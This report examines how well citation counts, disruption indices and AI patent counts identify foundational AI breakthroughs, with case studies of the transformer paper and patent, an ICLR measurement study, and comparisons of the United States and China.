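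Another option is to measure how unequally citations are spread instead of adding them up, since a breakthrough redistributes them. But inequality has its own long-term trend. *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008) reports that at the start of the twentieth century, 10% to 20% of papers received all the citations within two years of publication. By 2005 the figure was 80% in medicine and 60% in the natural sciences and engineering. Pan and colleagues also found that inequality had fallen, which they attributed largely to the shrinking share of uncited papers. More references leave fewer papers uncited, so a measure of inequality such as the Gini coefficient could fall even while the most important papers pulled further ahead of the rest.

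Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, analysed 106,622 papers from 13 leading AI conferences between 2000 and 2024. They found that the citation gap between a few very successful papers and the rest widened between 2010 and 2019. They suggest several possible causes, including breakthroughs such as the transformer, the growth of the field, and the time papers have had to accumulate citations. The data can't separate these causes, but a widening gap is closer to what we would expect from a breakthrough than a rising total is.

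### Citation habits differ within AI

Counting AI as one field hides large differences between its parts. Li and colleagues compare conferences by their h-index, the largest number *h* for which a conference has *h* papers with at least *h* citations each. CVPR has an h-index of 634, and the other two computer vision conferences in the study score above 350. ICML and NeurIPS, which cover machine learning in general, score between 300 and 400. SIGIR, a conference on search engines and information retrieval, scores around 200.

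Size explains some of this, because a conference with more papers has more chances to produce highly cited ones. The study includes 28,934 papers on computer vision and only 7,280 on natural language processing. But size doesn't explain everything. The web and information retrieval group has 23,025 papers, yet its most-cited paper has only 2,549 citations, while the top five papers in machine learning and in natural language processing each have more than 5,000. A threshold of 3,000 citations would therefore include papers from both of those subfields and none from web and information retrieval.

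The transformer paper has the most citations of any in the study, with 21,210. The true number is probably higher, since Li and colleagues warn that OpenAlex, their source, can count different versions of a paper separately. A paper whose citations are split between a preprint and a conference version may therefore fall short of a citation threshold.

Citations have also been arriving faster. Among papers that reached 25 citations, the average time to get there fell from about 1,150 days to about 700 over the study period. Computer vision papers averaged around 800 days, less than papers in the other subfields. Li and colleagues attribute the faster citations to preprints and shared code, which let other researchers start using new work before the conference takes place. At least two other factors would produce the same trend. Later papers had more authors around to cite them, and the figures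 for the most recent years leave out papers that will reach 25 citations but haven't yet.

Normalising citation counts by subfield would remove the average difference between vision and information retrieval papers, which makes sense for a university deciding whom to promote but may not suit a forecaster. If vision papers receive more citations because vision has advanced faster, normalisation hides that faster progress. But raw counts overstate progress in vision if the extra citations arise because vision researchers write more papers and cite more work in each.

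### Who leads depends on the measure

Comparisons between countries avoid some of the problems with trends because a citation from 2024 counts the same for every country, but the result still depends on how papers are weighted. The AI Index 2026 reports papers, citations and the top 100 papers for 2024. Yicai Global's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* reports figures from the Nature Index, which covers only papers in top journals.

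| Measure, 2024 | China | United States | China relative to US |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 17.8% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| Citations to AI papers (Stanford HAI) | 20.6% | 12.6% | 1.6 |
| Citations to AI papers in top journals (Yicai Global) | 40.2% | 42.9% | 0.9 |
| Papers in the top 100 (Stanford HAI) | 41 | 46 | 0.9 |

China has more than twice as many papers as the United States but slightly fewer of the most-cited ones. The first two rows imply that the average American paper received about 1.5 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. The AI Index papers with no known country lower both percentages but should affect the comparison between them less.

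The result also depends on how exclusive the list is. The commentator Poleg uses OpenAlex to track AI articles in the top 10% by citations, and finds that China has overtaken the United States. His figures include only papers that have had three years to collect citations, so they cover a somewhat earlier period than the 2024 top 100. This difference in timing can't explain the gap between the two results, because China was further behind in the AI Index top 100 in those earlier years. China seems to have many good papers, while the United States still has slightly more of the few at the very top, though the two sources also define AI research differently.

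The top 100 has moved in China's favour:

| Papers in the top 100 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 64 | 58 | 50 | 46 |
| China | 33 | 34 | 34 | 41 |

With only 100 papers, some of the change could be luck. If each place on the list independently had a 40% chance of going to a paper with a Chinese author, the counts for two years would typically differ by about seven. China's rise from 34 to 41 is no larger than that. The American decline of 18 over three years is harder to explain by chance.

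Stanford HAI credits an international paper to every country involved. The ten places in its chart have 119 credits between them for 2023 and 155 for 2024. China gained seven papers, but its share of those credits fell from 29% to 26%. The chart may leave out countries that did well in 2023 but not in 2024, which would exaggerate the increase in credits. Stanford HAI also warns that the list can change as papers collect more citations, and the 2024 papers have had the least time to do so.

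Filtering can also make almost no difference to a trend. Stanford HAI's AI Index 2026 counts 5.6 million AI projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Many are personal experiments that attract no attention, and only 206,880 (3.7%) have ten or more stars, which users give to projects to show interest. The report finds that the number of these projects has followed a similar growth path to the total. A forecaster would therefore draw much the same conclusion about the pace of growth from either series, even though the filter removes 96% of the projects.

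This doesn't necessarily mean that the quality of the average project has held steady. Users gave AI projects 18.2 million new stars in 2025, up from 14 million in 2023, so the fixed ten-star threshold may now be easier to reach, as with citations.

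## How well do citations identify foundational AI breakthroughs?

Highly cited papers have influenced many other papers, but later AI capabilities don't necessarily depend on them. Researchers have checked citation rankings against expert judgement, mostly by using awards and asking authors which earlier work mattered to them.

### Agreement with experts

Many AI conferences give test-of-time awards to papers that they published ten or more years earlier. *CausalCite* (Kumar, Jin and colleagues, 2023) compared each of 72 winners from ten leading AI conferences with ten randomly chosen papers from the same conference and year. The correlation between a paper's citation count and winning an award was 0.491. This is better than it looks, because the correlation could only reach 1 if all the winners had the same number of citations and all the other papers had the same lower number.

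It is also an easy test, because a conference paper picked at random is unlikely to be well known. *Go Wide, Go Deep* (2019) describes a harder test, which ranked each of 40 award winners by citations after ten years against the most-cited 5% of papers from the same period. A winner scored 1 for coming first, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. The average score was 0.77, slightly higher than if half the winners had come first and half second.

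Part of this agreement is circular, because some conferences, including SIGIR, automatically nominate the five most-cited papers of a year for the award. Citations therefore partly determine which papers the experts consider.

Committees also reward things that citations don't measure. *Analysis of h-index for research awards* (2023) reports that committees at VLDB, a database conference, especially value a paper's effect on products and services. A paper that engineers use every day may have few citations, because most engineers don't write papers.

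Even after unimportant citations are removed, citation counts don't always match awards. *Crystal* (2026) presents a method for identifying citations that show a high impact on the citing paper. Among the 1996 papers considered for an award by the Association for Computational Linguistics, the one with the most high-impact citations (712) won. But another winner, by Carletta, had 190, while a paper by Ratnaparkhi with 229 did not win. The association gives at most two awards a year to papers of that age, so some strong candidates will miss out.

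Authors can say more directly which papers influenced them. Kumar and colleagues used 1,037 papers whose authors had marked which of their references significantly affected their research. Citation counts predicted these choices with 71% accuracy. The count of "highly influential" citations from Semantic Scholar, a free database of papers, reached 75%, but it did worse than ordinary citation counts at identifying award winners, with a correlation of 0.317.

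*Status drives how we cite* (2020), a survey of thousands of authors, supports citation counts more strongly. It found that the most highly cited papers were also the most likely to have changed which problems researchers worked on and how. By this account, the top 10% of papers, which can receive as much as half of all citations, have an even larger share of real influence. However, in a randomised experiment from the same project, researchers rated papers as lower in quality when they saw low citation counts. The opinions of experts who know the counts are therefore not a fully independent check on them.

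Experts have more trouble recognising important work when it is new. Kumar and colleagues developed a measure of a paper's influence that had a correlation of 0.64 with test-of-time awards but only 0.348 with best-paper awards, which committees give at the time of the conference. Citations also benefit from hindsight, so a fair comparison would have to use citation counts and expert judgments from the same number of years after publication.

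None of these studies tests for foundational breakthroughs. Test-of-time awards go to far too many papers for each to underlie much of later AI. Even if every foundational paper were highly cited, most highly cited papers would not be foundational. Suppose ten AI papers from 2024 eventually prove foundational, and all ten are among the most cited 1%, which contains about 2,580 papers. Only one in 258 of those papers would be a breakthrough. At best, a citation threshold can produce a shortlist for experts to read.

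### What a ranking of AI papers gets right and wrong

A ranking can't safely combine citation counts from different databases. ResNet, a 2016 paper on image recognition by researchers at Microsoft, has between 103,756 and 254,074 citations depending on the database, according to Slashdot's *The Most-Cited Papers of the Twenty-First Century* (2025). It has 224,554 in Hugging Face's *openalex scraper*, a copy of OpenAlex records from August 2026. Li and colleagues used an OpenAlex count for the transformer paper that was less than a tenth of that, although the paper already had 68,064 citations in Semantic Scholar by 2023. Much of the gap comes from OpenAlex splitting up the paper's records.

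Journalists at *Nature* dealt with this by ranking papers separately in five databases and taking the median rank, as Bela describes in the *South China Morning Post*. Pearson, Ledford and colleagues (2025) published the resulting list as *The most-cited papers of the twenty-first century*. The table shows the ranks of AI papers on that list, taken from the University of Toronto's *Three papers authored by U of T computer scientists* and from Bela. The last six rows show results that current AI systems depend on but that are not on the list.

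| Paper or result | Contribution | Place among the century's 25 most-cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet (2016) | Made very deep neural networks easier to train | 1st |
| Transformer (2017) | The design behind most large language models | 7th |
| AlexNet (2012) | Showed how well deep networks could recognise images | 8th |
| "Deep learning" (2015) | A review of the field | 16th |
| Random forests (2001) | A method that combines many decision trees | In the top 25 |
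| U-Net (2015) | A network for outlining objects in medical images | In the top 25 |
| Scikit-learn (2011) | A free software library | In the top 25 |
| ImageNet (2009) | A large collection of labelled images | In the top 25 |
| Adam (2014) | A method for adjusting a network during training | Not in the top 25 |
| Scaling laws (2020) | Showed that larger language models improve predictably | Not in the top 25 |
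| Learning from human feedback (2022) | Used people's preferences to train a language model to follow instructions | Not in the top 25 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting (2022) | Got language models to write out intermediate steps | Not in the top 25 |
| Backpropagation (1986) | The standard way to work out how each connection in a network should change | Too old for the list |
| LSTM (1997) | A network that can retain information over long sequences | Too old for the list |

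The ranking captures some important breakthroughs. Its top ten includes AlexNet, which started the rush into deep learning, and the transformer. ResNet's first place is easier to defend than it seems, because the transformer uses the same kind of shortcut connections between layers that ResNet made popular. The top three neural network papers on the list alone give a reasonable outline of how the field developed up to 2017.

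Citation counts also rank three related language-processing papers in a sensible order. By 2023, the transformer paper had 68,064 citations in Semantic Scholar; BERT, which adapted the transformer, had 59,486; and RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, had 14,434. But BERT has nearly as many citations as the transformer paper, even though BERT could not exist without the transformer.

Kumar and colleagues tried to separate the papers more clearly by asking what would have happened to later work if a paper had never existed. For each later paper *b* that cites paper *a*, they look for up to ten papers from the same year on similar topics that don't build on *a*. They then compare citations on a logarithmic scale and add up the differences:

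$$\text{TCI}(a) = \sum_{b}\left(y_b - \hat{y}_b\right)$$

Here *y<sub>b</sub>* is the base-10 logarithm of *b*'s citations, and *ŷ<sub>b</sub>* is a weighted average for the similar papers. Dividing the total by the number of papers that cite *a* gives 0.771 for the transformer, 0.683 for BERT and 0.480 for RoBERTa. So papers that cite the transformer typically have about six times as many citations as similar papers, compared with three times for those that cite RoBERTa. The transformer may not have caused all of this difference, because well-funded laboratories may have adopted it sooner and their papers might have attracted more citations anyway. Kumar and colleagues mention that their method leaves out author information, which they consider a possible factor.

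Some papers in the table rank higher by citations than they would as breakthroughs. A review such as "Deep learning" is a convenient reference for a whole field, but it describes discoveries from earlier papers. Scikit-learn saves researchers a great deal of programming but doesn't make AI systems capable of anything new. Geoffrey Hinton, a co-author of both AlexNet and the review, told *Nature* that AI papers have an advantage because so many other fields draw on them. U-Net's citations probably reflect its use in medicine at least as much as its effect on AI.

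Datasets are harder to judge. ImageNet had 57,200 citations by 2023, many of them presumably from researchers who simply used the images. But AlexNet needed a large set of labelled images to show what deep networks could do, so ImageNet is arguably foundational too. U-Net also mattered beyond medicine, since image generators such as Stable Diffusion used a version of it. A forecaster who excluded all tools and datasets would miss some of the work that later progress depended on.

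The same pattern appears across science. The second most-cited paper of the century is a guide to analysing gene expression data. Its authors wrote it to give others something to cite after journal reviewers had rejected references to a technical manual. The sociologist Misha Teplitskiy said that scientists say they value theory and discoveries too, but "in practice the methods get cited more". *《自然》独家发文* (Zhang, 2025) notes that the top 25 includes none of the papers on the first mRNA vaccines, CRISPR gene editing, the Higgs boson or the first measurement of gravitational waves. A paper on graphene that led to a Nobel Prize is an exception. Nature's *The top 100 papers*, an earlier ranking that covered all years, also lacked the papers announcing some of the most famous discoveries.

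This preference for methods should matter less in AI, where most breakthroughs are methods. The transformer is a major advance that other researchers can use directly. Scaling laws are more like a scientific discovery, and far fewer people need to cite them. Only a few organisations can afford to train the largest models, so a result can guide enormous investments while having little effect on the average paper.

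The papers on learning from human feedback and chain-of-thought prompting also had only about three years to collect citations before *Nature* made its list. Adam had longer, but OpenAlex records it as a preprint, and databases that leave out preprints will miss citations to it.

A paper can also keep a high citation count after its method has become less important. The 2014 paper on generative adversarial networks, which create images by training two networks against each other, has more than 105,000 citations on Google Scholar, according to Scientific American. Most leading image generators now use other methods. The information scientist Alberto Martín Martín called raw citation counts "crude metrics" when commenting there on the citation record of Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper.

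### Papers that are recognised late

Some foundational work takes much longer to get noticed than the transformer did. In a separate analysis, Nature ranked works by how often papers from 2023 cited them. ResNet came first again, with 19,826 to 33,339 citations depending on the database. The LSTM paper, by then 26 years old, came tenth. LSTM networks became widely used only once researchers had enough data and computing power to train them well. In 2000, the paper's citations would have given a forecaster little reason to pick it out.

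Papers that attract little attention for many years and then suddenly become popular are known as sleeping beauties. In 2015, Ke and co-authors developed a way to identify them, and *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Huang, 2026) compares them with AI papers that reviewers undervalue. Citation history can reveal sleeping beauties only after they become popular. Until then, it can't distinguish a future breakthrough from the many papers that will never become popular.

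Wang, Veugelers and Stephan warned in 2017 that citation indicators can be biased against novel work because new approaches often take longer to gain recognition. One explanation is that researchers have to learn an unfamiliar method before they can build on it, but can use an improvement to a familiar one immediately.

This makes it difficult to choose a citation window. A short window favours work that people could adopt quickly, while a longer one gives papers that gain citations slowly a better chance of being identified but delays the assessment.

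AI researchers' practice of posting preprints shortens some of these delays, but not those caused by a missing prerequisite. An idea that needs computers a thousand times more powerful may not be widely cited until they exist. A late rise in citations to an old method is still useful evidence to a forecaster that something has changed, although the cause may be better hardware rather than a new idea.

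### Measuring whether a paper replaced earlier work

Ordinary citation counts don't distinguish between a paper that replaces earlier work and one that improves it. The disruption index tries to. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it for patents in 2017, and other researchers then applied it to papers. The idea is that if a paper makes its predecessors obsolete, later authors will cite it without citing the works in its reference list. If it only adds to them, later authors will cite both. The index is

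$$D = \frac{n_f - n_b}{n_f + n_b + n_k}$$

where *n<sub>f</sub>* is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, *n<sub>b</sub>* is the number that cite both, and *n<sub>k</sub>* is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the paper itself. The result is between −1 and 1. A score of 1 means that everyone cites the paper alone, and −1 means that everyone who cites the paper cites some of its references too.

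The table works through an invented paper and three changes that have nothing to do with how original it was.

| Situation | Cite only the paper | Cite both | Cite only its references | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60 | 20 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Later papers have longer reference lists | 45 | 35 | 20 | 0.10 |
| One of its references is extremely popular | 60 | 20 | 920 | 0.04 |
| The database has lost its reference list | 80 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

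Park, Leahey and Funk used the index in 2023 to argue that papers and patents had been getting less disruptive for decades. If that were true of AI, a forecaster might expect fewer breakthroughs per thousand papers. But the example shows that the index can also fall for at least two other reasons.

In their work on citation inflation, Petersen and colleagues objected that longer reference lists make it more likely that a later author will cite both a paper and something it built on.

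Missing data can also distort the disruption index. A paper with no recorded references scores 1 if anyone cites it, because the database lists no predecessors for later papers to cite. Suppose that every paper in two periods has a true score of 0.1, but the database lacks references for 40% of the older papers and 5% of the newer ones. The average score would fall from 0.46 to 0.145, a drop of more than two-thirds, only because the records had improved. Critics argue that missing references account for much of the decline that Park and colleagues reported. *Citations Are Late* (Ustyuzhanin, Trofimova and Zuenko, 2026) describes a substantial literature showing that the index depends on database coverage, the number of references and many choices researchers make in calculating it. The decline is therefore weak evidence that science is running out of breakthroughs.

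Research on AI papers gives a more direct reason to doubt the index. Ustyuzhanin and colleagues calculated it for language-processing papers from the years when the transformer was displacing recurrent networks such as LSTM. The share of papers using recurrent networks fell from 43% in 2016 to 7% in 2022, while the transformer's share rose from zero to 47%. Although this was an unusually clear case of one method replacing another, three versions of the disruption index stayed close to zero throughout.

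BERT scored −0.06. Bahdanau and colleagues' paper on attention, which introduced an idea that the transformer relies on, scored 0.10. The transformer paper had no usable score because its OpenAlex records are split.

BERT's low score makes some sense, because authors often cite BERT and the transformer together. BERT built on the transformer and did not replace it, yet much later work depended on BERT. Displacing its references is neither necessary nor sufficient for a paper to be foundational. The problem in the third row of the table also applies here. Any paper that cites the transformer has a huge *n<sub>k</sub>*, because so many others cite the transformer but not that paper, and this pushes its score towards zero.

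Researchers usually calculate the index from five years of citations. The transformer paper appeared in the second quarter of 2017, so its score would not have been available until the second quarter of 2022. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a large language model based on the transformer, two years earlier.

### The study of 36,113 ICLR papers

Huang tested the disruption index against three alternatives in July 2026. The study covers 36,113 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) between 2017 and 2025. ICLR is a large machine learning conference that publishes reviewers' scores, including those for rejected papers.

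Two of the alternatives give each paper a position in a mathematical space by taking many random walks through the citation network. Papers that often appear near each other on these walks end up close together. The simpler version, node2vec, ignores the direction of citations when taking these walks. It then measures the distance between a paper's references and the papers that cite it.

The embedding disruptiveness measure (EDM) keeps track of direction. It gives each paper a past vector **p**, based on the work that came before it, and a future vector **f**, based on the work that followed. The score is

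$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{p}}{|\mathbf{f}|\,|\mathbf{p}|}$$

The fraction is close to 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, so Δ is close to 0. Δ rises as the later work moves away from the earlier work. The last alternative is a language model that reads only a paper's title and abstract and rates its potential for disruption from 0 to 10.

Huang mainly tested whether the four measures could identify highly cited papers, defined as the 739 (about 2% of the total) that at least 33 other ICLR papers cite. A second test used 50 papers that a different language model had labelled as disruptive or not. The results are given as AUC, the probability that a measure ranks a randomly chosen paper from the target group above a randomly chosen one from outside it. Random ranking would give an AUC of 0.5.

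| Measure | Share of papers it can score | AUC for highly cited papers | AUC for papers a language model called disruptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDM | 62% | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Disruption index | 35% | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Node2vec | 18% | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Language model rating | 100% | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| Citation count | not given | circular | 0.53 |

EDM's 0.83 shows that it is good at finding highly cited papers, but this doesn't independently test whether it finds breakthroughs, since the question is whether highly cited papers are breakthroughs. Huang leaves citation counts out of the main comparison because they would score a perfect 1 by definition. EDM has a milder version of the same problem, because it uses the citation network that determines which papers are highly cited, and its training gives extra weight to well-cited earlier papers.

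In the last column, which doesn't define success by citations, EDM and citation counts do about as well as chance. This is weak evidence against them, because only nine of the 50 papers were labelled disruptive and the labelling model was often inconsistent. Its two runs labelled seven and four papers disruptive, with only two in common. The language model rating scored higher, at 0.75, but this mainly shows that two language models judge abstracts somewhat similarly. A test with human experts would be more informative.

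EDM is also unstable. When Huang shortened the calculation and ran parts of it in parallel, its AUC for highly cited papers was still between 0.72 and 0.76, but the new ranking of papers had a slightly negative correlation with the original. Another shortened version, run from three different random starting points, had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.61, about the same as the ordinary disruption index. Forecasters therefore can't rely on a single EDM score to decide whether a particular paper is a breakthrough.

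Some of the low scores look wrong too. A 2021 paper on score-based generative models, which won an ICLR award and became important for AI image generation, ranked below almost three-quarters of papers on EDM. Huang explains that the paper extended an existing line of research, so its past and future vectors stayed similar. BERT scores low on the disruption index for much the same reason.

### What the growth figures show

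Huang also studied "topic initiators", papers that might have changed the field's direction. A paper counts as one if its topic's share of ICLR papers at least doubled from the two years before publication to the three years after. On average, these topics' shares grew to 5.91 times their earlier level, while those of comparison topics shrank to 0.78 times theirs. Huang reports the ratio between the groups as 7.55.

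Much of that difference follows from the definition. A paper counts as a topic initiator only if its topic's share at least doubled, so even the slowest-growing topic in the group would have exceeded the comparison average by a factor of about 2.6. Comparing papers with similar citation counts reduced the ratio to 6.31 but didn't change how Huang had selected the initiators.

The "topic initiator" label also depends only on a paper's topic and year, so it doesn't identify who started a topic. If a topic takes off, every paper on it from that year qualifies, including minor ones. Huang found 3,063 topic initiators across 113 topics, an average of 27 per topic. The 7.55 figure describes how fast certain topics grew, so forecasters can't treat it as the effect of a typical breakthrough paper.

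"Topic bridges" are papers followed by more citations between their own topic and others. These citations grew by an average factor of 11.52, the largest figure in the study, but a few extreme cases account for much of that, and the median was 4.36. The average number per year rose only 3.5-fold, from 242 to 849. The 11.52 figure compares the same topics before and after publication, although Huang's abstract presents it as a comparison with similar papers. ICLR grew from 489 submissions in 2017 to 11,663 in 2025, so citations between topics would have increased even without bridging papers.

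Reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with EDM (no stronger than 0.005 in either direction), and accepted and rejected papers had nearly the same average EDM. Huang suggests that reviewers look for rigour and immediate contributions, which may have little to do with a paper's long-term effect. EDM's instability may also explain the result, since a noisy measure correlates weakly with almost anything. Reviewers are inconsistent as well. In a NeurIPS experiment that Huang cites, two committees reviewed the same 166 papers and reached different decisions on 25.9% of them.

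Huang opens with four examples of work that reshaped AI: word2vec (a way of representing words as numbers), the transformer, large-scale pre-training and learning from human feedback. None of the papers Huang cites for these examples was submitted to ICLR from 2017 to 2025, so the study can't show whether any of its measures would have identified them.

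## What do AI patent counts capture and leave out?

Unlike the ICLR submissions in Huang's study, the patent record includes the transformer. Google applied for a patent on it 20 days before the paper came out, and the paper's eight authors are also the patent's inventors. This makes it possible to compare how papers and patents record the same breakthrough.

### The transformer patent

The table compares the dates in the patent record with the publication of *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), the transformer paper. Most of the patent dates come from the front page of Google's second American patent on the design, *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2020). The first American grant date comes from Patent Leaderboard's *Ashish Teku Vaswani*, and the publication and Canadian grant dates come from an official Canadian record, *Patent 3144674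 Summary* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2023).

| Date | Event | Time since the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | Google files a first provisional application | 20 days before |
| 12 June 2017 | The paper appears | |
| 4 August 2017 | Google files a second provisional application | 2 months |
| 23 May 2018 | Google files an international application | 11 months |
| 28 June 2018 | Google files its first full American application | 12 months |
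| 29 November 2018 | The application becomes public | 17 months |
| 22 October 2019 | First American patent | 28 months |
| 21 July 2020 | Second American patent | 37 months |
| 10 October 2023 | Canadian patent | About 76 months |

A provisional application secures an early filing date, but no examiner assesses it. The applicant then has 12 months to file full applications at home and abroad that keep that date. Google filed its international application on the last day of those 12 months.

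Google also had a good reason to file before its researchers posted the paper. European law doesn't allow a patent on something the inventor has already made public, while American law lets inventors file up to a year afterwards.

The transformer patent application became public in November 2018, just over 18 months after the first filing. By then Google had already published BERT, the transformer's best-known early successor, so someone who followed only patents would have learned about the transformer after BERT was out.

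Patent counts take even longer to appear. The AI Index counts only granted patents, and the data in its 2026 edition end at 2024. With the same two-year delay, the transformer patent would have entered the total in 2021, a year after OpenAI released GPT-3. CSET counts applications, which should make its figures more timely, but the version in Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence patents submitted* (2026) still ended at 2021 when it was updated that April.

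One invention can also produce many documents. The European Patent Office's *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (2023) is a further European application from the same 2017 filings. Google filed another American application in January 2024, and the US patent office published it that May as *Attention-Based Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Gomez and colleagues, 2024). Patent researchers call the filings that protect one invention a patent family. In the 2026 AI Index, Stanford HAI counts each family once and credits it to the office that first granted a patent (Stanford HAI, 2026, appendix). The transformer should therefore add one to the American total for 2019.

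### How to identify an AI patent

Anyone counting AI patents has to decide which patents are about AI, as with papers. *Owning the Intelligence* (2025), a study of AI patents worldwide, reviews the main methods for doing this and their weaknesses.

The oldest method of identifying AI patents uses the subject codes that patent offices assign to each patent. The transformer patent has codes from the group for neural networks, so this method would find it. Codes make a count easy to reproduce, but offices are slow to create them for new technologies and don't always apply them consistently.

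A keyword search can include new terms as soon as people start using them, but it also picks up irrelevant patents and can miss relevant ones. For example, the abstract of the patent on the transformer architecture never uses the word "transformer", so searching abstracts for that word would miss it and return patents on electrical transformers. A search for "neural network" would find it.

Compilers can also look for patents that cite AI research. The transformer patent, for example, cites the papers on LSTM and Adam. Finally, compilers can train a classifier to identify AI patents, as some do for papers. Classifiers tend to be more accurate, but they need a lot of training data, and it can be hard to tell why they included a particular patent.

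Many recent counts combine methods, such as classification codes and keywords. The OECD's *Identifying emerging AI technologies using patent data* uses both, and its lists are designed to be easy to update for developments such as generative AI. Stanford HAI also uses both, after machine-translating foreign titles and abstracts into English. AI models suggested some of its keywords, and people checked the results to remove false matches.

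The method used to identify AI patents greatly affects the count. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence as a General Purpose Technology with Patent Data* (Hötte, Tarannum and colleagues, 2022) applied four methods to US patents granted between 1990 and 2019. One came from the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency, and another from the US Patent and Trademark Office.

| Method | AI patents found | Growth in the last years studied |
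|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 67,187 | Speeding up |
| Codes and keywords (WIPO) | 158,652 | Speeding up |
| Citations to AI research | 178,004 | Slowing down |
| Trained classifier (USPTO) | 595,047 | Slowing down |

The longest list has almost nine times as many patents as the shortest. Together the four methods found 735,565 patents, but only 1.36% of these, or about 10,000, were found by all four. When Schoeberl and colleagues tried four methods on papers, 12% of the papers identified were found by all four.

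Part of the disagreement arises because the lists differ in size. The keyword list is so short that the four methods could have agreed on 9% at most. But even among the keyword patents, only about 15% are on all three other lists.

The trends are a bigger problem for a forecaster, because the same patent records show AI invention either taking off or levelling off, depending on how AI patents are identified. Hötte and colleagues don't name a best method and recommend using several. The patents they identified by keyword had the fastest growth since 2010 and the widest use across fields of technology, as economists would expect of a technology like electricity. But they suggest that this may be because the keywords favour deep learning. They leave open whether such a list would cover other kinds of AI in future, so a forecaster who relies on one might miss the next foundational breakthrough.

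### Two editions of the AI Index

The AI Index has also changed how it counts patents. The 2021 edition reports patents published, while the 2026 edition reports patents granted.

| Edition | First figure | Last figure | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 21,806 (2000) | 101,876 (2019) | 8% |
| 2026 | 3,866 (2010) | 131,121 (2024) | 29% |

Comparing the last two figures would suggest that AI patenting grew by 29% in five years. Stanford HAI's *The 2025 AI Index Report* (2025), which uses the newer approach, reports growth of 29.6% in 2023 alone.

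The older series has more than five times as many patents in 2000 as the newer one has in 2010, so growth can't explain the difference. Patent offices publish many applications they never grant, and the two editions also use different databases and definitions of AI. In the older data, only 8% of the 2020 records included a country or region.

Editions that use the same approach agree much more closely. The 2025 edition gives 122,511 patents for 2023, and the growth rate in the 2026 edition implies about 121,200.

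### What patents add

Patents are most useful for following applied and commercial work. The three AI patents that Stanford HAI describes as examples cover a way to divide computing power between online services, a system for predicting which infrastructure a natural hazard will hit, and a headset that generates three-dimensional views. Denmark's AI patents are concentrated in energy and wind power. None of these inventions is likely to be a foundation for later AI research.

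Patents also cover companies that rarely publish papers. A car manufacturer may publish almost no AI papers, for example, but its patent applications still become public. *Owning the Intelligence* matches the AI Index patents granted from 2010 to 2023 with their owners. Multinationals make up 23% of the firms and hold 56% of the patents. Universities and other educational institutions hold just over 18%, although they produced about two-thirds of the 2024 AI papers with a known affiliation.

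Another advantage is that every filing has an official date. For example, the patent record shows that Google had a description of the transformer ready by 23 May 2017. These dates help historians more than forecasters, who can't see a filing until it becomes public.

### Why foundational ideas may not become patents

Patent law excludes some of the most important ideas in AI. The European Patent Convention rules out patents on mathematical methods and computer programs "as such". The US Supreme Court decided in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on an ordinary computer doesn't make it patentable. AI inventions are near the limit of what can be patented because they involve algorithms and mathematical relationships, as CSET points out in a summary by the data graphics site Voronoi.

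Lawyers can often get a new network design into the patent record by claiming a machine that runs it. The first claim in the Canadian transformer patent is for a system of computers and storage devices that runs a certain kind of neural network. Google also applied for a patent on the decoder-only transformer, the version behind OpenAI's GPT models, in *Attention-Based Decoder-Only Sequence Transduction Neural Networks* (Goodrich, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020). Scaling laws are harder to patent because there is no obvious machine to claim.

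The rules on what can be patented can also change. In January 2019 the US patent office gave examiners new guidance that narrowed what they should treat as an abstract idea. That guidance alone could raise the number of AI patents.

Companies may also prefer to keep an invention secret. To get a patent, which usually lasts about 20 years, they have to disclose how the invention works. That is more worthwhile for a device that competitors could buy and take apart than for a method of training language models, which competitors can't see from outside. Even with a patent, the owner would struggle to find out whether a rival was using the method in its own data centres.

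Some inventors publish their ideas without applying for a patent. Once an idea is public, nobody else can patent it, so publication is a cheap way for a company to make sure it can keep using its own work. *Sequence Transduction Neural Networks With Localized Self-Attention* (Ding and Soricut, 2019) describes a variant of the transformer in language much like that of a patent application. Ding and Soricut posted it on Technical Disclosure Commons, a site for publishing inventions, under a licence that lets anyone reuse the text. Whatever the motive for disclosures like this, patent counts leave them out.

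Researchers have reason to publish because papers bring them credit and help them find their next job. The transformer's inventors published a paper and got a patent, but a university group with no money for lawyers may well publish without applying for a patent.

### China's share and the incentives behind it

According to Stanford HAI, China accounted for 74.2% of AI patents granted in 2024, the United States for 12.1% and Europe for 3%. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015, while China's has risen from under 20% over the past decade.

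These figures show which office first granted a patent, not where the inventors live. If a British laboratory gets its first patent on an invention from the US patent office, the invention counts as American. CSET instead uses the country where the inventor first applied, and *Owning the Intelligence* uses the location of the applicant or its parent company.

China also leads when patents are counted by the applicant's location. Applicants in China hold 220,463 of the patents from 2010 to 2023, compared with 80,371 for applicants in the United States. That ratio of 2.7 to 1 is smaller than the 6 to 1 in the AI Index for 2024, probably in large part because most of China's growth is recent.

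Government policy has given Chinese inventors extra reasons to file. Local governments began to subsidise patent fees around 1999, and national plans have included targets for the number of patents per 10,000 people. Both encourage people to apply for patents on inventions they would otherwise not have thought worth the cost. In January 2021 China's patent office told local governments to stop subsidising applications by the end of June and to phase out payments for granted patents by 2025. The government's target for 2025 covered only "high-value" patents.

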